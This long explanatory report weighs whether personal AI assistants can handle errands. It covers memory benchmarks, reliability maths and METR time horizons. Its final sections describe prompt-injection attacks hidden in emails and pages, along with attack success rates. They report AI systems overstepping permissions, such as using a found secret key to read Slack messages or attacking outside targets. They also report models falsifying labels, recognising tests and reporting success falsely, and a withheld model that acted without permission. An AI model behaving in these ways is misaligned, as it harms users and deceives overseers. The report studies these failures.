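An agent can also recall the right information and then fail on the website. With PACMEM, Claude Haiku 4.5 identified the past session a PersonaTrail user was referring to 97% of the time but returned to the right page only 69% of the time. For requests that involved several websites, the figures were 87% and 42%. In Persona2Web, the three best models completed an average of only 23.8% of tasks even when the request spelled everything out. Their success rate fell to 16.3% when the user didn't name the website and to 7.8% when the preferences were missing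 too. So most failures on the vague requests would probably have happened even if the requests had been explicit, and agents that get better at using websites should score higher even if they don't understand users any better.

Persona2Web's 13% success rate is also unstable. Kim and colleagues repeated part of the experiment in March 2026, about three months after the original runs. GPT-4.1 got slightly better at choosing the right websites and preferences, but its success rate fell from 13% to about 2%. The researchers consider the results consistent, partly because GPT-4.1 still beat the other model they reran. That may be enough to rank models, but not to forecast how often an assistant will complete a task.

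In their tests, GPT-4.1's success rate was between 25% and 27% with a written profile that stated the user's preferences outright, about twice its rate with a browsing history that only implied them. Spending five minutes writing down details such as the dentist, the school run and a partner's number might therefore help an assistant more than a year of browsing history.

### Larger context windows

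A context window is the maximum amount of text that a model can process at once. Windows have grown so much that some people expect searches that miss relevant messages to stop being a problem, because an assistant could load all of a user's messages instead of searching them.

Models can evidently cope with some clutter in a person's record. P-ContextBench put each person's entire record in the context window and varied the amount of filler, meaning ordinary messages with no useful evidence in them. Raising the filler from 1 to 2.5 times the amount of evidence barely changed accuracy on the harder questions, which went from 51.2% to 50.5%. Adding decoys, messages that seemed relevant but concerned somebody else, also made almost no difference.

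But they got only about half marks, even when given every relevant message. The records were also small, with about 180 pieces of evidence per person plus the filler, far less than most people's inboxes hold. The decoys were clearly about another person, so they were easier to rule out than messages about, say, a second friend called Sam.

Qin, Zhang and colleagues (2026) report a less favorable result in *Memorizing Who, Knowing How*. They tested assistants on 20 fictional users, whose preferences and ways of doing things changed over 25 sessions each. The agent completed 83.9% of the tasks that involved using applications when it was given exactly the right memories, and 21.5% when it was given the whole history.

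Using the whole history still scored higher than some purpose-built memory systems, such as Mem0 (12.4%) and Zep (18.4%), and about the same as the memory method from Claude Code (22.4%). The best system, which the researchers trained for this kind of task, reached 37.9%. Many of these methods used a small Qwen model to manage memories, so commercial versions might do better.

Scores fell most with old evidence when the assistant had the whole history in its context window. If the evidence was more than a week old, scores for using it dropped by an average of 30 points, compared with 18 points for vector search. As the history grew, fewer failures came from missing evidence. The share that came from facts the assistant had but did not connect, or from an old fact that competed with a newer one, rose from 60% in early sessions to 73% in late ones. In the dentist errand, the assistant might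 have both Dr Okafor's name and the news of the retirement but still ask the clinic for Dr Okafor.

PersonaTrail provides similar evidence. Gemini 3 Flash returned to a page the user had described 62% of the time with both kinds of PACMEM memory, but only 11% of the time when it used the raw browsing history.

A larger context window gives an assistant access to a user's records, but access is only part of the difficulty. Better models seem to help more. On the same P-ContextBench records, Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 72.9% on facts that had changed, compared with 50.0% for the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5. If newer models keep improving at this, the gap between having the records and understanding them could close fairly quickly. However, no model can learn about a user's school run if the user has left no trace of it.

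### Synthetic people

Four of the five tests use invented people, mainly because researchers can't easily collect and publish real inboxes. Readers could object that invented lives are unlike real ones.

Brown and colleagues did the most to answer it. They started with profiles that match US census statistics and expanded each into a life story through an interview of more than 100 questions. They cite an earlier study in which simulations based on such interviews predicted real people's survey answers quite well. But that study interviewed 1,052 real people, while GPT-5.5 generated the material in P-ContextBench, so the earlier result is weak evidence of how realistic that material is.

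The synthetic records make the tests too easy by leaving out much of the uncertainty an assistant would face with real users. A second model checked that each hidden fact in P-ContextBench could be recovered from the messages, and the researchers discarded evidence that failed the check. PersonaTrail likewise includes only requests that an agent can fulfil, and gives each user one stable preference of each kind. Real users change their minds, and some of what matters is never recorded, so an assistant needs to recognise when it doesn't know. In Persona2Web, one agent instead made up a preference for products with at least four stars and acted as if it had found this in the user's history. *CUE-Mem* (2026) tests whether assistants recognise missing information, using questions where the right answer is that the history contains too little evidence.

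They also make the tests too hard, because the researchers deliberately hid the facts. Only 3.6% of the entries in Persona2Web's histories state a preference explicitly. Facts are often easier to find in a real inbox, where the clinic's reminder probably has the dentist's name in the subject line. AdaptArena shows each preference in just one past session, so an agent has to treat a single event as a habit to succeed, which would often be a mistake with a real user.

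Without a user's history, one of the two harnesses in Persona2Web asked the user for the missing details and stopped, which counted as a failure. That grade is right for a task the assistant must complete unattended. But most people would happily answer "Which dentist?" once, so these scores understate how useful an assistant could be when the user is available to answer questions.

RealWebAssist is the only one of the five that uses real people's words, and its results are no more encouraging. The best system, which combined OpenAI's o3 with a model that locates things on a page, chose the right place to click 76.7% of the time but completed only 14.0% of whole tasks. The recordings show behavior that invented requests tend to lack, such as people changing their minds after reading a review, saying "select the one to the right", and giving shorter instructions once the helper had learned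 how they liked to pick dates.

That makes it more realistic about language, but it is weak evidence about personal context. The ten participants were about 20 years old on average and worked in 40-minute sessions on tasks the researchers had set. The models had to remember what had happened a few pages earlier, but didn't need to know personal facts such as who the user's partner was. The models also date from 2025. *MobileMem* (2026) describes its material as covering a year of real user activities, but it is a memory benchmark and doesn't test whether an assistant can complete an errand.

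The synthetic tests are therefore better at showing where assistants fail than at predicting how often they will. The drop in performance from recall to action is probably real, because it appears in several tests that different groups built in different ways. We don't know how large it will be for an actual user in December 2026.

### Facts an assistant should leave out

Even an assistant with a good memory has to judge which memories to use, since most of them are irrelevant to any given task. *How Does Personalized Memory Shape LLM Behavior?* (2026) sorts memories by how much they should influence the assistant. For example, a liking for Sichuan food is irrelevant to a weather forecast but may influence a dinner order, whereas being vegetarian should always determine what the assistant orders.

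Assistants can give even a relevant fact the wrong weight. *PersEvalBench* (2026) describes a user with severe social anxiety who needs private one-to-one sessions and once added that a female practitioner would be nice "if possible". The user then urgently needs a dermatologist. An assistant that filters mainly by the practitioner's sex treats a mild preference as a rule, and the user may wait longer for an appointment. In another example, an assistant infers a tight budget for a child's birthday party because the user once skipped an expensive trip to Las Vegas, although the user has just said that money is no concern.

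Irrelevant memories are mostly annoying in conversation, but they matter more when the assistant acts. *Beyond Similarity* (2026) reports that they changed the details agents filled in when using tools, and that failures rose substantially once agents had a memory, even though the memories were true and came from ordinary use. In the dentist errand, an old note that the user prefers the branch near the office could lead the assistant to book an appointment there, even if the usual dentist doesn't work at that branch.

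Other facts are relevant but private. Researchers often analyze these cases using contextual integrity, Helen Nissenbaum's 2004 theory that privacy depends on whether information flows appropriately for its setting, not on whether it is secret. *The Claws in Plain Sight* (2026) defines such a flow by the sender, the recipient, the person the information is about, the type of information, and the conditions for sharing it. For example, a postal address is appropriate for a delivery but may not be in a request for product support.

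The clinic needs the user's name and phone number but doesn't need to know about the job interview. The partner needs the new time, but the assistant can't easily tell whether the partner knows about the interview. Permission to read the calendar doesn't include permission to tell others about the interview.

CIMemories, a 2025 benchmark, tests whether models share the personal details a task needs and withhold the rest. *Mitigating Over-Personalization in LLMs via Structured Memory* (2026) reports that leading models broke these rules for up to 69% of the details. That figure is the worst case and comes from models that are now old, but it shows that capable models could still reveal too much. Newer tests also cover personal facts that a model mentions to the user at the wrong moment. *PersonaMem-v3* (2026) gives the example of a hotel recommendation that brings up the user's earlier interest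 in facial cosmetic surgery, which would be awkward if a colleague could see the screen.

People also differ on what counts as appropriate. *When Disability Disclosure Travels* (2026) reports that, among 300 ChatGPT users, safeguards such as anonymisation affected judgements more than the recipient's trustworthiness did. Anonymisation may work for statistics or product research, but not for booking a dentist. For errands like this, the assistant has to choose what to disclose each time, and the safest text to the partner is probably the shortest: "Dentist moved to Thursday at 2.30."

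## Whether usual success becomes dependable success

An assistant that knows the right dentist and the right day can still fail by clicking on the wrong slot. The errand has seven steps, but most take several clicks, so an agent might need about 40 actions. If the agent gets each action right with probability *p*, independently of the others, it gets all *n* actions right with probability *p*ⁿ.

An agent that gets each action right 98% of the time has a 45% chance (0.98⁴⁰) of completing 40 actions without a mistake, so it would fail at more than half of these errands. At 99.9% per action, the chance rises to 96%. To complete 99% of the errands, the agent could make only about one mistake in 4,000 actions.

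Repeated errands multiply in the same way. Testers use two measures with confusingly similar names. *pass@k* is the chance that at least one of *k* attempts at a task succeeds, and *pass^k* is the chance that all of them do. If the attempts are independent,

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ and pass^k = pᵏ.

An agent that succeeds 90% of the time is almost certain to succeed at least once in eight attempts, but it has only a 43% chance of succeeding in all eight. The chance of at least one success is the right measure for a programmer who can run several versions and keep the one that works. Somebody who reorders the same prescription every month needs to know the chance that every attempt succeeds. That measure is associated with τ-bench, a 2024 test of agents that deal with simulated customers.

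Testers can estimate pass^k from a limited number of runs by calculating the share of possible groups of k runs in which every run succeeded. If an agent succeeds in 6 of 8 runs, 15 of the 28 possible pairs contain two successes, so the estimate of pass^2 is 54%.

### Clustered failures, and mistakes that agents repair

In practice, attempts at the same task are not independent. Suppose an assistant always completes nine of ten kinds of errand and never completes the tenth. Its success rate is 90%, and its average chance of succeeding eight times in a row at the same errand is also 90%. That chance would be 43% if each attempt independently had a 90% chance of success.

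Real agents fall somewhere between these extremes. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports results for GPT-5, a model from August 2025, on software tasks that take an expert between 90 minutes and three hours. GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third of the tasks, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. If every attempt had been a coin toss, GPT-5 would have succeeded six times out of six on fewer than 2% of the tasks.

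The pattern holds across METR's data. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) reports that 83% of the sets of repeated runs were all successes or all failures, compared with about 60% expected if the runs were independent.

An assistant that has reordered the same groceries six times will probably manage the seventh, so users can learn which errands to hand over. But retrying a failed errand often doesn't help, because the agent meets the same obstacle again, such as a date picker it can't operate. A previously reliable errand, such as booking a clinic appointment, could also start failing every time if the clinic redesigns its booking page.

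The multiplication also counts every mistake as a failed errand, but an agent can sometimes recover. If it picks the wrong date, it may notice on the next page and go back. An agent with 98% accuracy per action that notices and repairs nine in ten of its mistakes will finish 92% of 40-action errands instead of 45%. Checking its own work therefore improves reliability far more than a small gain in clicking accuracy would, though it can't undo some mistakes, such as a text already sent to the wrong person.

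Longer tasks may also make the individual steps harder. Zhao tested this with Qwen3-8B, a small open model, on chains of simple arithmetic in which each answer feeds into the next. The model got the first 24 steps all right in 697 of 800 runs when the task ended there, but in 573 when the same task continued to step 48. A second model, gpt-oss-20b, did 31.5 percentage points worse on the first 48 steps when the task had 96 steps than when it ended at 48.

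Much of the effect seemed to come from the longer lists of numbers in the prompt. Experiments on small models doing arithmetic are weak evidence about how GPT-6 Astra would perform on a booking page, but they do undermine the idea that an agent has one fixed accuracy per step. For example, adding "and move my physio appointment too" to a request for a dentist appointment could make the dentist booking itself more likely to go wrong.

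### Time horizons and Ord's half-life

Nobody can easily count the steps in a large, varied set of tasks, so METR measures length by the time a person needs. An agent's *time horizon* is the length of task, in skilled-human time, that it completes with a stated probability, usually 50%. METR pays skilled professionals to do most of the tasks and averages their successful times. It runs the agent on each task several times, then fits a curve of the form

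log(p / (1 − p)) = α − β log₂ t,

where *p* is the chance of success on a task that takes a person time *t*. The 50% horizon is the point where the curve crosses one half. It measures difficulty, not how long an agent can work alone, and agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete.

The philosopher Toby Ord proposed a simpler model. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, suggested that an agent has a constant chance of failing during each minute that a person would need for the task. Success then declines like a radioactive isotope:

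S(t) = 2^(−t / T₅₀),

where T₅₀ is the 50% horizon, or half-life. Doubling the length of a task squares the chance of success, so an agent with a 50% chance of getting through Monday's work has a 25% chance of getting through both Monday's and Tuesday's. The horizon for any other success rate *p* is

Tₚ = T₅₀ × ln p / ln 0.5.

This makes the 80% horizon about a third of the 50% horizon, the 90% horizon about a seventh, the 99% horizon about a seventieth, and the 99.9% horizon about a seven-hundredth.

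METR's latest paper, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), reported on 20 November that the best public models had a 50% horizon of up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers. Under Ord's model, an agent with a 27-hour 50% horizon would have an 80% horizon of about 8.7 hours, a 90% horizon of 4.1 hours, a 99% horizon of 23 minutes and a 99.9% horizon of a little over two minutes.

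METR's published 80% horizons allow a partial check of the model. Ord used METR's figures for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025) lists those for two later models.

| Model | 50% horizon | 80% horizon predicted by a constant failure rate | 80% horizon from METR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 59 minutes | 19 minutes | 15 minutes |
| o3 | 92 minutes | 30 minutes | 20 minutes |
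| GPT-5 | 137 minutes | 44 minutes | 25 minutes |

The prediction was too high each time, and the gap grew. Ord considered the gap for Claude 3.7 Sonnet to be within the margin of error, which was reasonable for one model. GPT-5's 80% horizon is only slightly more than half the predicted one.

The error matters more at higher success rates. If the 27-hour agent's success curve had the same form as METR's and the steepness implied by those two GPT-5 figures, its 80% horizon would be 4.9 hours and its 99% horizon would be about six minutes, not 23. Neither 99% figure was measured. METR doesn't publish a 99% horizon because measuring one would take many more very short tasks, and a few broken tasks could badly distort the result.

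By 2026 Ord had changed his mind. Zhao quotes his new conclusion that agents' failure rates "systematically decline as the task goes on". Zhao argues that METR's success curves cannot establish this either, because tasks of the same length differ in difficulty. If an agent had a half-life of ten minutes on half of all tasks and ten hours on the other half, its average success rate would be 74% on ten-minute tasks, 47% on one-hour tasks and 44% on two-hour tasks. The decline would slow because the agent would already have failed most of the hard tasks, even though its failure rate was constant within each task. Ord had mentioned this possibility in a footnote to the original paper.

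Zhao cites an analysis of repeated runs, which found that the task length at which an agent has an even chance of succeeding four times out of four is about 2.3 or 2.4 times shorter than its ordinary 50% horizon. Ord's simplest model, which assumes a constant failure rate and equally hard tasks at any given length, predicts that it would be four times shorter. Agents are therefore more consistent than the model predicts, but their 80% horizon is shorter than it predicts. Both results make sense if agents fail some short tasks nearly every time.

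### How fast the nines arrive

In METR's original data, the 50% horizon doubled every 212 days and the 80% horizon every 213. Ord's model explains why the two are so close, because halving the failure rate per minute doubles every horizon. The model also implies how long each of Karpathy's nines should take. Cutting failures on a short task to a tenth takes about 3.3 doublings, or 23 months at seven months per doubling. This happens to fall within the 20 to 30 months per nine that he remembered from Tesla.

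Kinniment and colleagues now put the doubling time at about 3.6 months and say the horizon was around an hour in March 2025. At that pace, each tenfold cut in the failure rate would take a year. If the trend continued and applied to errands, an assistant that completed 90% of some kind of errand today would reach 99% in late 2027 and 99.9% in late 2028.

The trend is fairly solid for software. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) varied how the analysis handled uncertainty in how long tasks take humans, and the doubling time never changed by more than 10%. The horizons of individual models were much less certain, and a systematic error in the human times could shift them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

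It is harder to say whether Ord's formula applies to errands, partly because errands are so short. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed METR's data on 228 tasks and 26 models and found that difficulty for AI hardly rose between tasks that take a person two minutes and tasks that take 30. Most errands fall in that range. Under Ord's formula, an agent is much less likely to fail at a five-minute task than at a half-hour one, but in these data an agent that often failed at the longer task would often fail at the shorter one too.

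The other problem is that errands happen on websites, where models do worse. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) estimated models' time horizons on nine benchmarks. Horizons were 50 to 200 minutes or more in software, mathematics contests and science questions, but 40 to 100 times shorter on OSWorld and WebArena, which test computer and web use. They were growing at a similar rate, however, and METR put computer use about two years behind. METR noted that OSWorld's developers had blamed 75% of failures on inaccurate mouse clicks, although that might not explain the poor results on WebArena.

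These estimates are rough. METR often had only one overall score for each model, so it assumed that success rates fell with task length as they did on its own tasks. It also had few domains with short horizons, and could not tell whether they would catch up or stagnate. Progress in a domain can stay slow, as it has in self-driving. Tesla's software was doubling its horizon about every 20 months. At that rate, each additional nine of reliability would take five and a half years, much longer than Karpathy recalled.

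Newer scores allow a crude update for computer use. In June 2026, leading models passed most of the original OSWorld's two-minute tasks but less than a quarter of the OSWorld 2.0 tasks that take under 45 minutes. Their 50% horizon for office work on a screen was therefore probably between two and 45 minutes. METR was already warning that its software tasks could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours. For a model with a 16-hour software horizon, the gap between software and computer use was still at least twentyfold. GPT-6 Astra has since improved computer use by an unknown amount.

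If computer use is still two years behind, its horizon in December 2026 is a bit under an hour, and it will reach 27 hours around the end of 2028. For the five-minute dentist errand, Ord's formula gives a 94% chance of success with a half-life of one hour and 99.8% with a half-life of 27 hours. A user with five such errands a week would see a failure about once a month with the shorter half-life and less than once a year with the longer one. Both estimates are probably optimistic, because tasks shorter than 30 minutes aren't much easier than 30-minute ones, and neither includes failures caused by the assistant not knowing about the school run.

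### Consistency outside the benchmarks

Most people's errands are short but messy, whereas METR's tasks come with clear instructions and an automatic check. METR describes its tasks as work that a new hire or freelancer could do without knowing the background, and warns that agents do worse on messier tasks.

Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, tried to measure the difference using data OpenAI and Google published about agents working inside the companies. He estimated that METR's tests would give the same models an 80% horizon 33 times longer than the one OpenAI observed and 41 times longer than Google's. His central estimates of the horizon for real work were about 12 minutes at OpenAI and nine at Google. He also found that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than the benchmark trend predicted.

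The exact ratios are not very reliable, because Naam inferred the METR figures from a general index of AI ability. Some of the tasks that staff gave the agents may also have been impossible, an objection Naam discusses. But the difference is more than thirtyfold, so it could be much smaller and still matter. It is also consistent with a smaller test in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, in which Hong (2026) gave six models real tasks from the research group Epoch AI. None of the models met the group's standard for an employee, including the two with the highest general scores.

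Reliability seems to rise about as fast as capability on tidy software tasks, and probably more slowly on real work. The trend is less clear for web tasks, because most published scores come from a single attempt at each task.

Averages hide several kinds of unreliability. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) treats consistency, robustness and predictability as separate things to measure. In the dentist errand, consistency means getting the same result if the user sends the same request twice. Robustness means coping when the user writes "shift my checkup" or the clinic changes its page. Predictability means that someone can tell in advance which errands will fail. An assistant could improve at one of these and not at the others.

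*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested consistency on questions that people find easy, such as how many of the front coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The 544 questions come in families of four close variants. The five best of 18 models answered 96% to 98% correctly on a single try, but averaged 85.8% when they had to be right consistently across repeated tries and variants. Across all 18 models, the rate of getting a family right at least once in four was 7.6 to 80.1 percentage points higher than the rate of getting it right four times out of four.

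Most of the drop to 86% comes from requiring all four answers to be right. Four independent answers at 97% each would all be right 89% of the time, so the best models were only slightly less consistent than that. The researchers also chose questions on which a failure would be surprising, and built them from ones that some model had already got wrong. The test is therefore good at finding weak spots but a poor guide to how often an assistant will run into them.

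It is still relevant to the web, because 73% of the wrong answers involved visual perception, and extra reasoning time helped much less with perception than with text. An agent that reads a booking calendar from a screenshot has to identify which squares are grey. If it misreads the column, more reasoning about the date won't help. An agent that reads the page's code or uses a connector avoids some of these errors, so the most reliable assistant for a particular clinic might not be the one with the most capable model.

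### How reliable an errand has to be

The success rate at which an assistant becomes dependable depends on how much harm an unnoticed mistake does and how long it takes to check for one.

Suppose checking the result takes *c* minutes and catches every mistake, and a mistake that slips through costs *L* minutes more than one the user catches. If the assistant fails with probability *q*, checking saves *qL* minutes on average. It is worth the trouble as long as *qL* is greater than *c*, so the user should stop checking only when

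q < c / L.

The minutes in this table are guesses, and they convert money and annoyance into time, but they show how far the standard can move.

| Errand | Time to check | Extra cost of an unnoticed mistake | Success rate at which checking stops being worthwhile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Make a playlist | 5 minutes | 2 minutes | Never worth checking |
| Order the weekly groceries | 2 minutes | 20 minutes | 90% |
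| Move a dentist appointment | 1 minute | 2 hours | 99.2% |
| Book flights for a family | 3 minutes | 30 hours | 99.8% |

An assistant with a 95% success rate is therefore already reliable enough to order groceries unsupervised, but far from reliable enough to book flights. Each nine is the same amount of progress on Karpathy's scale, but some nines let a given user delegate many more errands and others hardly any.

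When checks are quick, an assistant also has to be more reliable before it makes sense to stop checking. If reading the clinic's confirmation took ten minutes instead of one, it would make sense to stop at a success rate of about 92%, even though the assistant would be no safer, because checking would take more time than it saved.

People can benefit from an assistant whose work they check even if it is far less than 99% reliable. Suppose the dentist errand takes five minutes by hand, checking takes one, and the user does the errand by hand after catching a failure. Delegating saves four minutes when it works and loses one when it doesn't, so it saves time on average at any success rate above 20%. If the user doesn't check and loses two hours on each mistake, delegating saves time only above about 96%. This may explain how tens of millions of people could find assistants useful well before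 anyone could sensibly stop checking their work.

The calculation assumes that people check properly, but most of the paid testers in Anthropic's study of approvals did not. Attention probably fades further as an assistant improves, since someone who has approved 200 correct bookings is unlikely to read the next one closely. A better model could then make fewer mistakes while users miss a larger share of them. The costs in the table cover ordinary mistakes but not attacks, which are hard to predict from an assistant's past record.

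Some results take nearly as long to check as the original task took to do. A user can confirm in seconds that a hotel booking has the right dates and price, but would have to repeat the search to confirm that no better hotel was available. For such tasks, most people will check what they easily can and accept the rest, much as they would with a travel agent.

Making failures predictable could help more than adding another nine to the success rate. Suppose an assistant fails on 5 errands in 100, but asks its user to check 10 of the 100, and those 10 include nine-tenths of the failures. It would then fail on about one in 180 of the other errands. That meets the table's standard for leaving the dentist appointment unchecked, though the overall success rate is still 95%. The assistant wouldn't meet a strict definition of unattended completion, because it would still interrupt its user on one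 errand in ten. Many people would probably prefer it to one that never asked and failed 2% of the time without warning.

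## Whether an assistant can be trusted with accounts, messages and money

An assistant can move a dentist appointment to the Thursday the user asked for and still do harm. It might follow an instruction in a stranger's email and forward the user's insurance details, or pay £60 for an earlier slot without asking. A benchmark that checks only the clinic's records would pass both runs. The assistant might also report that the appointment has moved when the clinic has only put the user on a waiting list. The benchmark would fail that run, but the user would have no reason to doubt the report until Thursday.

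Success rates therefore don't help much in deciding whether to give an assistant access to a bank account. Developers now test separately for attacks, overstepping and false reports.

### Instructions hidden in a page or an email

If the assistant forwarded the insurance details, the prompt injection would have succeeded. Ordinary software resists such attacks by keeping commands and data apart. If someone types a command into the surname box on a clinic's form, a well-written program stores it as a surname. A language model receives commands and data together as text. The harness can label one passage as the user's request and another as the contents of a web page, and training can teach the model to give the page less authority, but the labels are also text that the model has to interpret.

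The model also cannot ignore every instruction it reads. The clinic's page tells visitors to choose a reason for their visit, and its reminder email may ask patients to complete a form beforehand. A useful assistant follows both instructions, but it also has to recognise that a nearly identical email, asking for the same form at a different address, is a fraud. To do this, it must judge who is asking and whether the user would want it to comply, and any system that relies on judgement will sometimes be wrong.

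OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety report released with the model on 3 September, describes tests with GPT-Red, an automated attacker. Astra resisted 99.79% of GPT-Red's indirect attacks (those hidden in third-party content), up from 96.23%. The failure rate therefore fell about eighteenfold, from 3.77% to 0.21%, which is more than one of Karpathy's nines (a tenfold drop).

Even so, small chances add up when an attacker can keep trying. If each attack has an independent 0.21% chance of success, the chance that at least one of 300 succeeds is

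1 − 0.9979³⁰⁰ ≈ 47%.

At the old failure rate, an attacker would have reached 47% after about 16 attempts.

The 0.21% applies to deliberate attacks by software built to find weaknesses, and most emails aren't attacks, so an ordinary user doesn't face a 47% risk after 300 emails or errands. The 47% also assumes that attempts are independent, which real ones aren't. But the real success rate per attack could be higher than 0.21%, because OpenAI used the same automated approach to train Astra, and the model may be best at resisting the kind of attack in the test. A criminal who discovers a new kind can send it to millions of people.

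An outside test by Gray Swan, a company that tests AI systems by attacking them, found a smaller improvement. It used 1,810 attacks from the company's own collection, designed to make agents steal or destroy data, compromise systems or move money. OpenAI reports that with 15 attempts at a scenario, the estimated chance of at least one success was 8.5% against Astra and 27.0% against GPT-5.6 Sol. That is about a threefold improvement, compared with eighteenfold in OpenAI's own test. If the attempts were independent, 8.5% would mean a success rate of about 0.6% per attempt, nearly three times the rate in OpenAI's test. The attacks date from April 2026 or earlier, so their creators were presumably not targeting Astra.

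The results for dots, which run on Astra, look better still. In each of 100 simulated runs, a dot received 500 emails, of which 166 were attempts to obtain private information, forward mail or divert payments. None of the 16,600 attacks succeeded, whereas about 35 would have at a 0.21% success rate. In a second test, the attacker kept rewriting one email in response to what the dot did, and failed in all 2,638 attempts.

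These figures are less conclusive than they seem. A third of each inbox was hostile, which might make any reader wary, while a real inbox may contain one attack among thousands of harmless messages. The emails within a run also weren't independent. If each run counts as a single trial, no successful attacks in 100 runs is still compatible with a true success rate of up to about 3%. And dots often stayed safe by withholding the risky action and notifying or asking the user, so part of the improvement came from acting less autonomously.

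Human testers found problems that the automated attacker had missed. They posed as colleagues, marketplace websites and other agents, and at first they exposed weaknesses in how dots disclosed sensitive information and asked for confirmation. OpenAI tightened the rules and retested some of the scenarios. It released dots with some known vulnerabilities because exploiting them typically took a lot of preparation and either advanced techniques or very permissive instructions from the user. But people give such instructions when they want an assistant to work unsupervised.

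### Doing more than the user allowed

An assistant can misuse an account even when no attacker is involved. OpenAI reported that bad outcomes fell 89% between GPT-5.6 Sol and Astra, from 22.0% of cases to 2.4%, on tasks it chose because they were likely to provoke bad behaviour. Having a second model review actions before they happened cut Astra's rate to 1.8%.

OpenAI also tested Anthropic's models and reported rates of 18.3% for Claude Fable 5, 11.5% for Claude Opus 5 and 9.5% for Claude Fable 5.1. It gave no figure for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. All the models ran in a generic harness without the extra protections products normally have, so the results compare models rather than finished assistants. The comparison also comes from a competitor of Anthropic and predates Claude Fable 5.2.

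The system card breaks down the results of a similar test by type of harm. The test uses realistic email, messaging, browsing and sales software, with ambiguous instructions and files that are easy to mix up, but every task can be done safely. OpenAI ran the models with and without a confirmation policy, a set of instructions about when to stop and ask the user.

| Bad outcome | Sol, no policy | Sol, with policy | Astra, no policy | Astra, with policy |
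|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any | 18.8% | 8.0% | 3.4% | 3.0% |
| Unauthorised transaction | 38.0% | 7.4% | 6.8% | 4.3% |
| Leak of data | 14.1% | 8.8% | 4.3% | 4.5% |
| Unauthorised message | 12.9% | 8.4% | 1.7% | 1.4% |
| Destructive action | 2.9% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

The overall rates differ somewhat from those in the launch announcement, so neither set is very precise. But Astra is clearly much better than Sol, and it almost never destroys things. Its remaining failures mostly involve money and private information, which a personal assistant handles most.

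Serious failures are much rarer in everyday work. OpenAI took 54,218 coding tasks that its staff had given to agents and simulated what Astra would have done next. An automated monitor flagged 34 cases, or about one in 1,600, as behaviour that a reasonable user would not expect and would strongly object to, compared with 73 for Sol. In one case, a user asked Astra to investigate duplicate notifications. Astra found a secret key in a service's settings and used it to read Slack messages without clear permission. A personal assistant might similarly find the partner's email password in an old note and log in to check whether the partner is free on Thursday.

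Users can prevent some of this by stating limits. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, gave Astra very difficult simulated hacking exercises in which internet access seemed to have been left on by accident. Astra attacked outside targets in 60 of 499 runs when the instructions didn't mention the internet, and in 2 of 500 when they ruled it out more explicitly. Hacking exercises are very different from booking a dentist, and Astra may have realised that the targets were fake. The difference between the two results is still relevant, because people seldom think to list what an assistant mustn't do.

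Astra is also less persistent than Sol after an access error or a warning. Sol looked for another way to finish the task in 64% of these runs, and Astra did so in 19%. If the clinic's page said that patients must phone to change an appointment, a persistent assistant might cancel the old booking and make a new one online. This would please some users, but others might lose their place with Dr Okafor.

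A weakness specific to always-on assistants is that they carry information from one job to the next. OpenAI gave dots a first task, then five or ten related ones, then a last one, and often changed what was permitted without announcing it. Dots overstepped in 8.6% of the seven-task sequences and 19.7% of the twelve-task sequences, so the rate more than doubled while the number of tasks rose by 71%. None of the breaches was severe, and typical ones were using information from an unrelated task or editing a shared document. But someone who relies on a dot could easily give it twelve tasks in a week.

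### Reporting success too soon

A false report does extra damage because it removes the user's reason to check. In a very simple test, OpenAI disabled the search tool and gave models questions that normally require a web search. Sol failed to mention that the tool was disabled in 77.8% of its final answers, compared with 1.6% for Astra. With the time budgets OpenAI used to study dots, Astra's rate was 2.5% to 3.3%.

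More realistic work gives assistants more chances to exaggerate in small ways. In the simulation of staff coding tasks, the monitor raised lower-severity flags on 13.6% of Astra's tasks and 19.5% of Sol's. These flags cover many kinds of behaviour, and OpenAI's examples of minor ones are overstating confidence and claiming too much success. An assistant would be exaggerating in this way if it said "Your appointment is confirmed" when the clinic had only acknowledged the request.

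Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, had Astra label data in a simulated research project. Astra falsified labels in 17 of 10,000 runs, compared with 36 of 100 for Sol. In answer to some follow-up questions, Astra repeated the false claims to a person. Apollo didn't treat the low rate as strong evidence of honesty because Astra often identified the situation as a test in its written reasoning, in 41.1% of samples at one high reasoning-effort setting and 50.6% at the maximum. A model that behaves well when it suspects a test may behave differently in a user's inbox, but Apollo's results don't show that Astra does.

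Newer models have not clearly improved on this. Mowshowitz (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, relays the main findings of OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), published on 17 November. Both new models did about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as people intend, but they were more likely to leave out known obstacles when reporting on their work. In the dentist errand, the assistant might report that it asked for Thursday but not mention that the clinic's page showed an error.

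### Why OpenAI withheld GPT-6.1 Astra

On 28 September 2026, the day before it introduced dots, OpenAI said it was holding back GPT-6.1 Astra, a model it had planned to release in October. Zeff (2026), in *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns*, reported that the model was better than earlier ones at completing difficult tasks from start to finish without human help. But it was less honest about what it had and hadn't done, and more likely to push ahead without asking permission, sometimes using outside tools and services when that might be unsafe.

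Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the company's latest model "didn't quite meet the bar", according to NPR's *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns, as industry faces pressure* (2026). The company had to weigh the model's greater persistence against its unauthorised behaviour. A week earlier, it had paused training of its most advanced models after disclosing that agents had exceeded their instructions. Jackson (2026), in *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*, credited OpenAI for the decision but argued that a private company shouldn't be making it.

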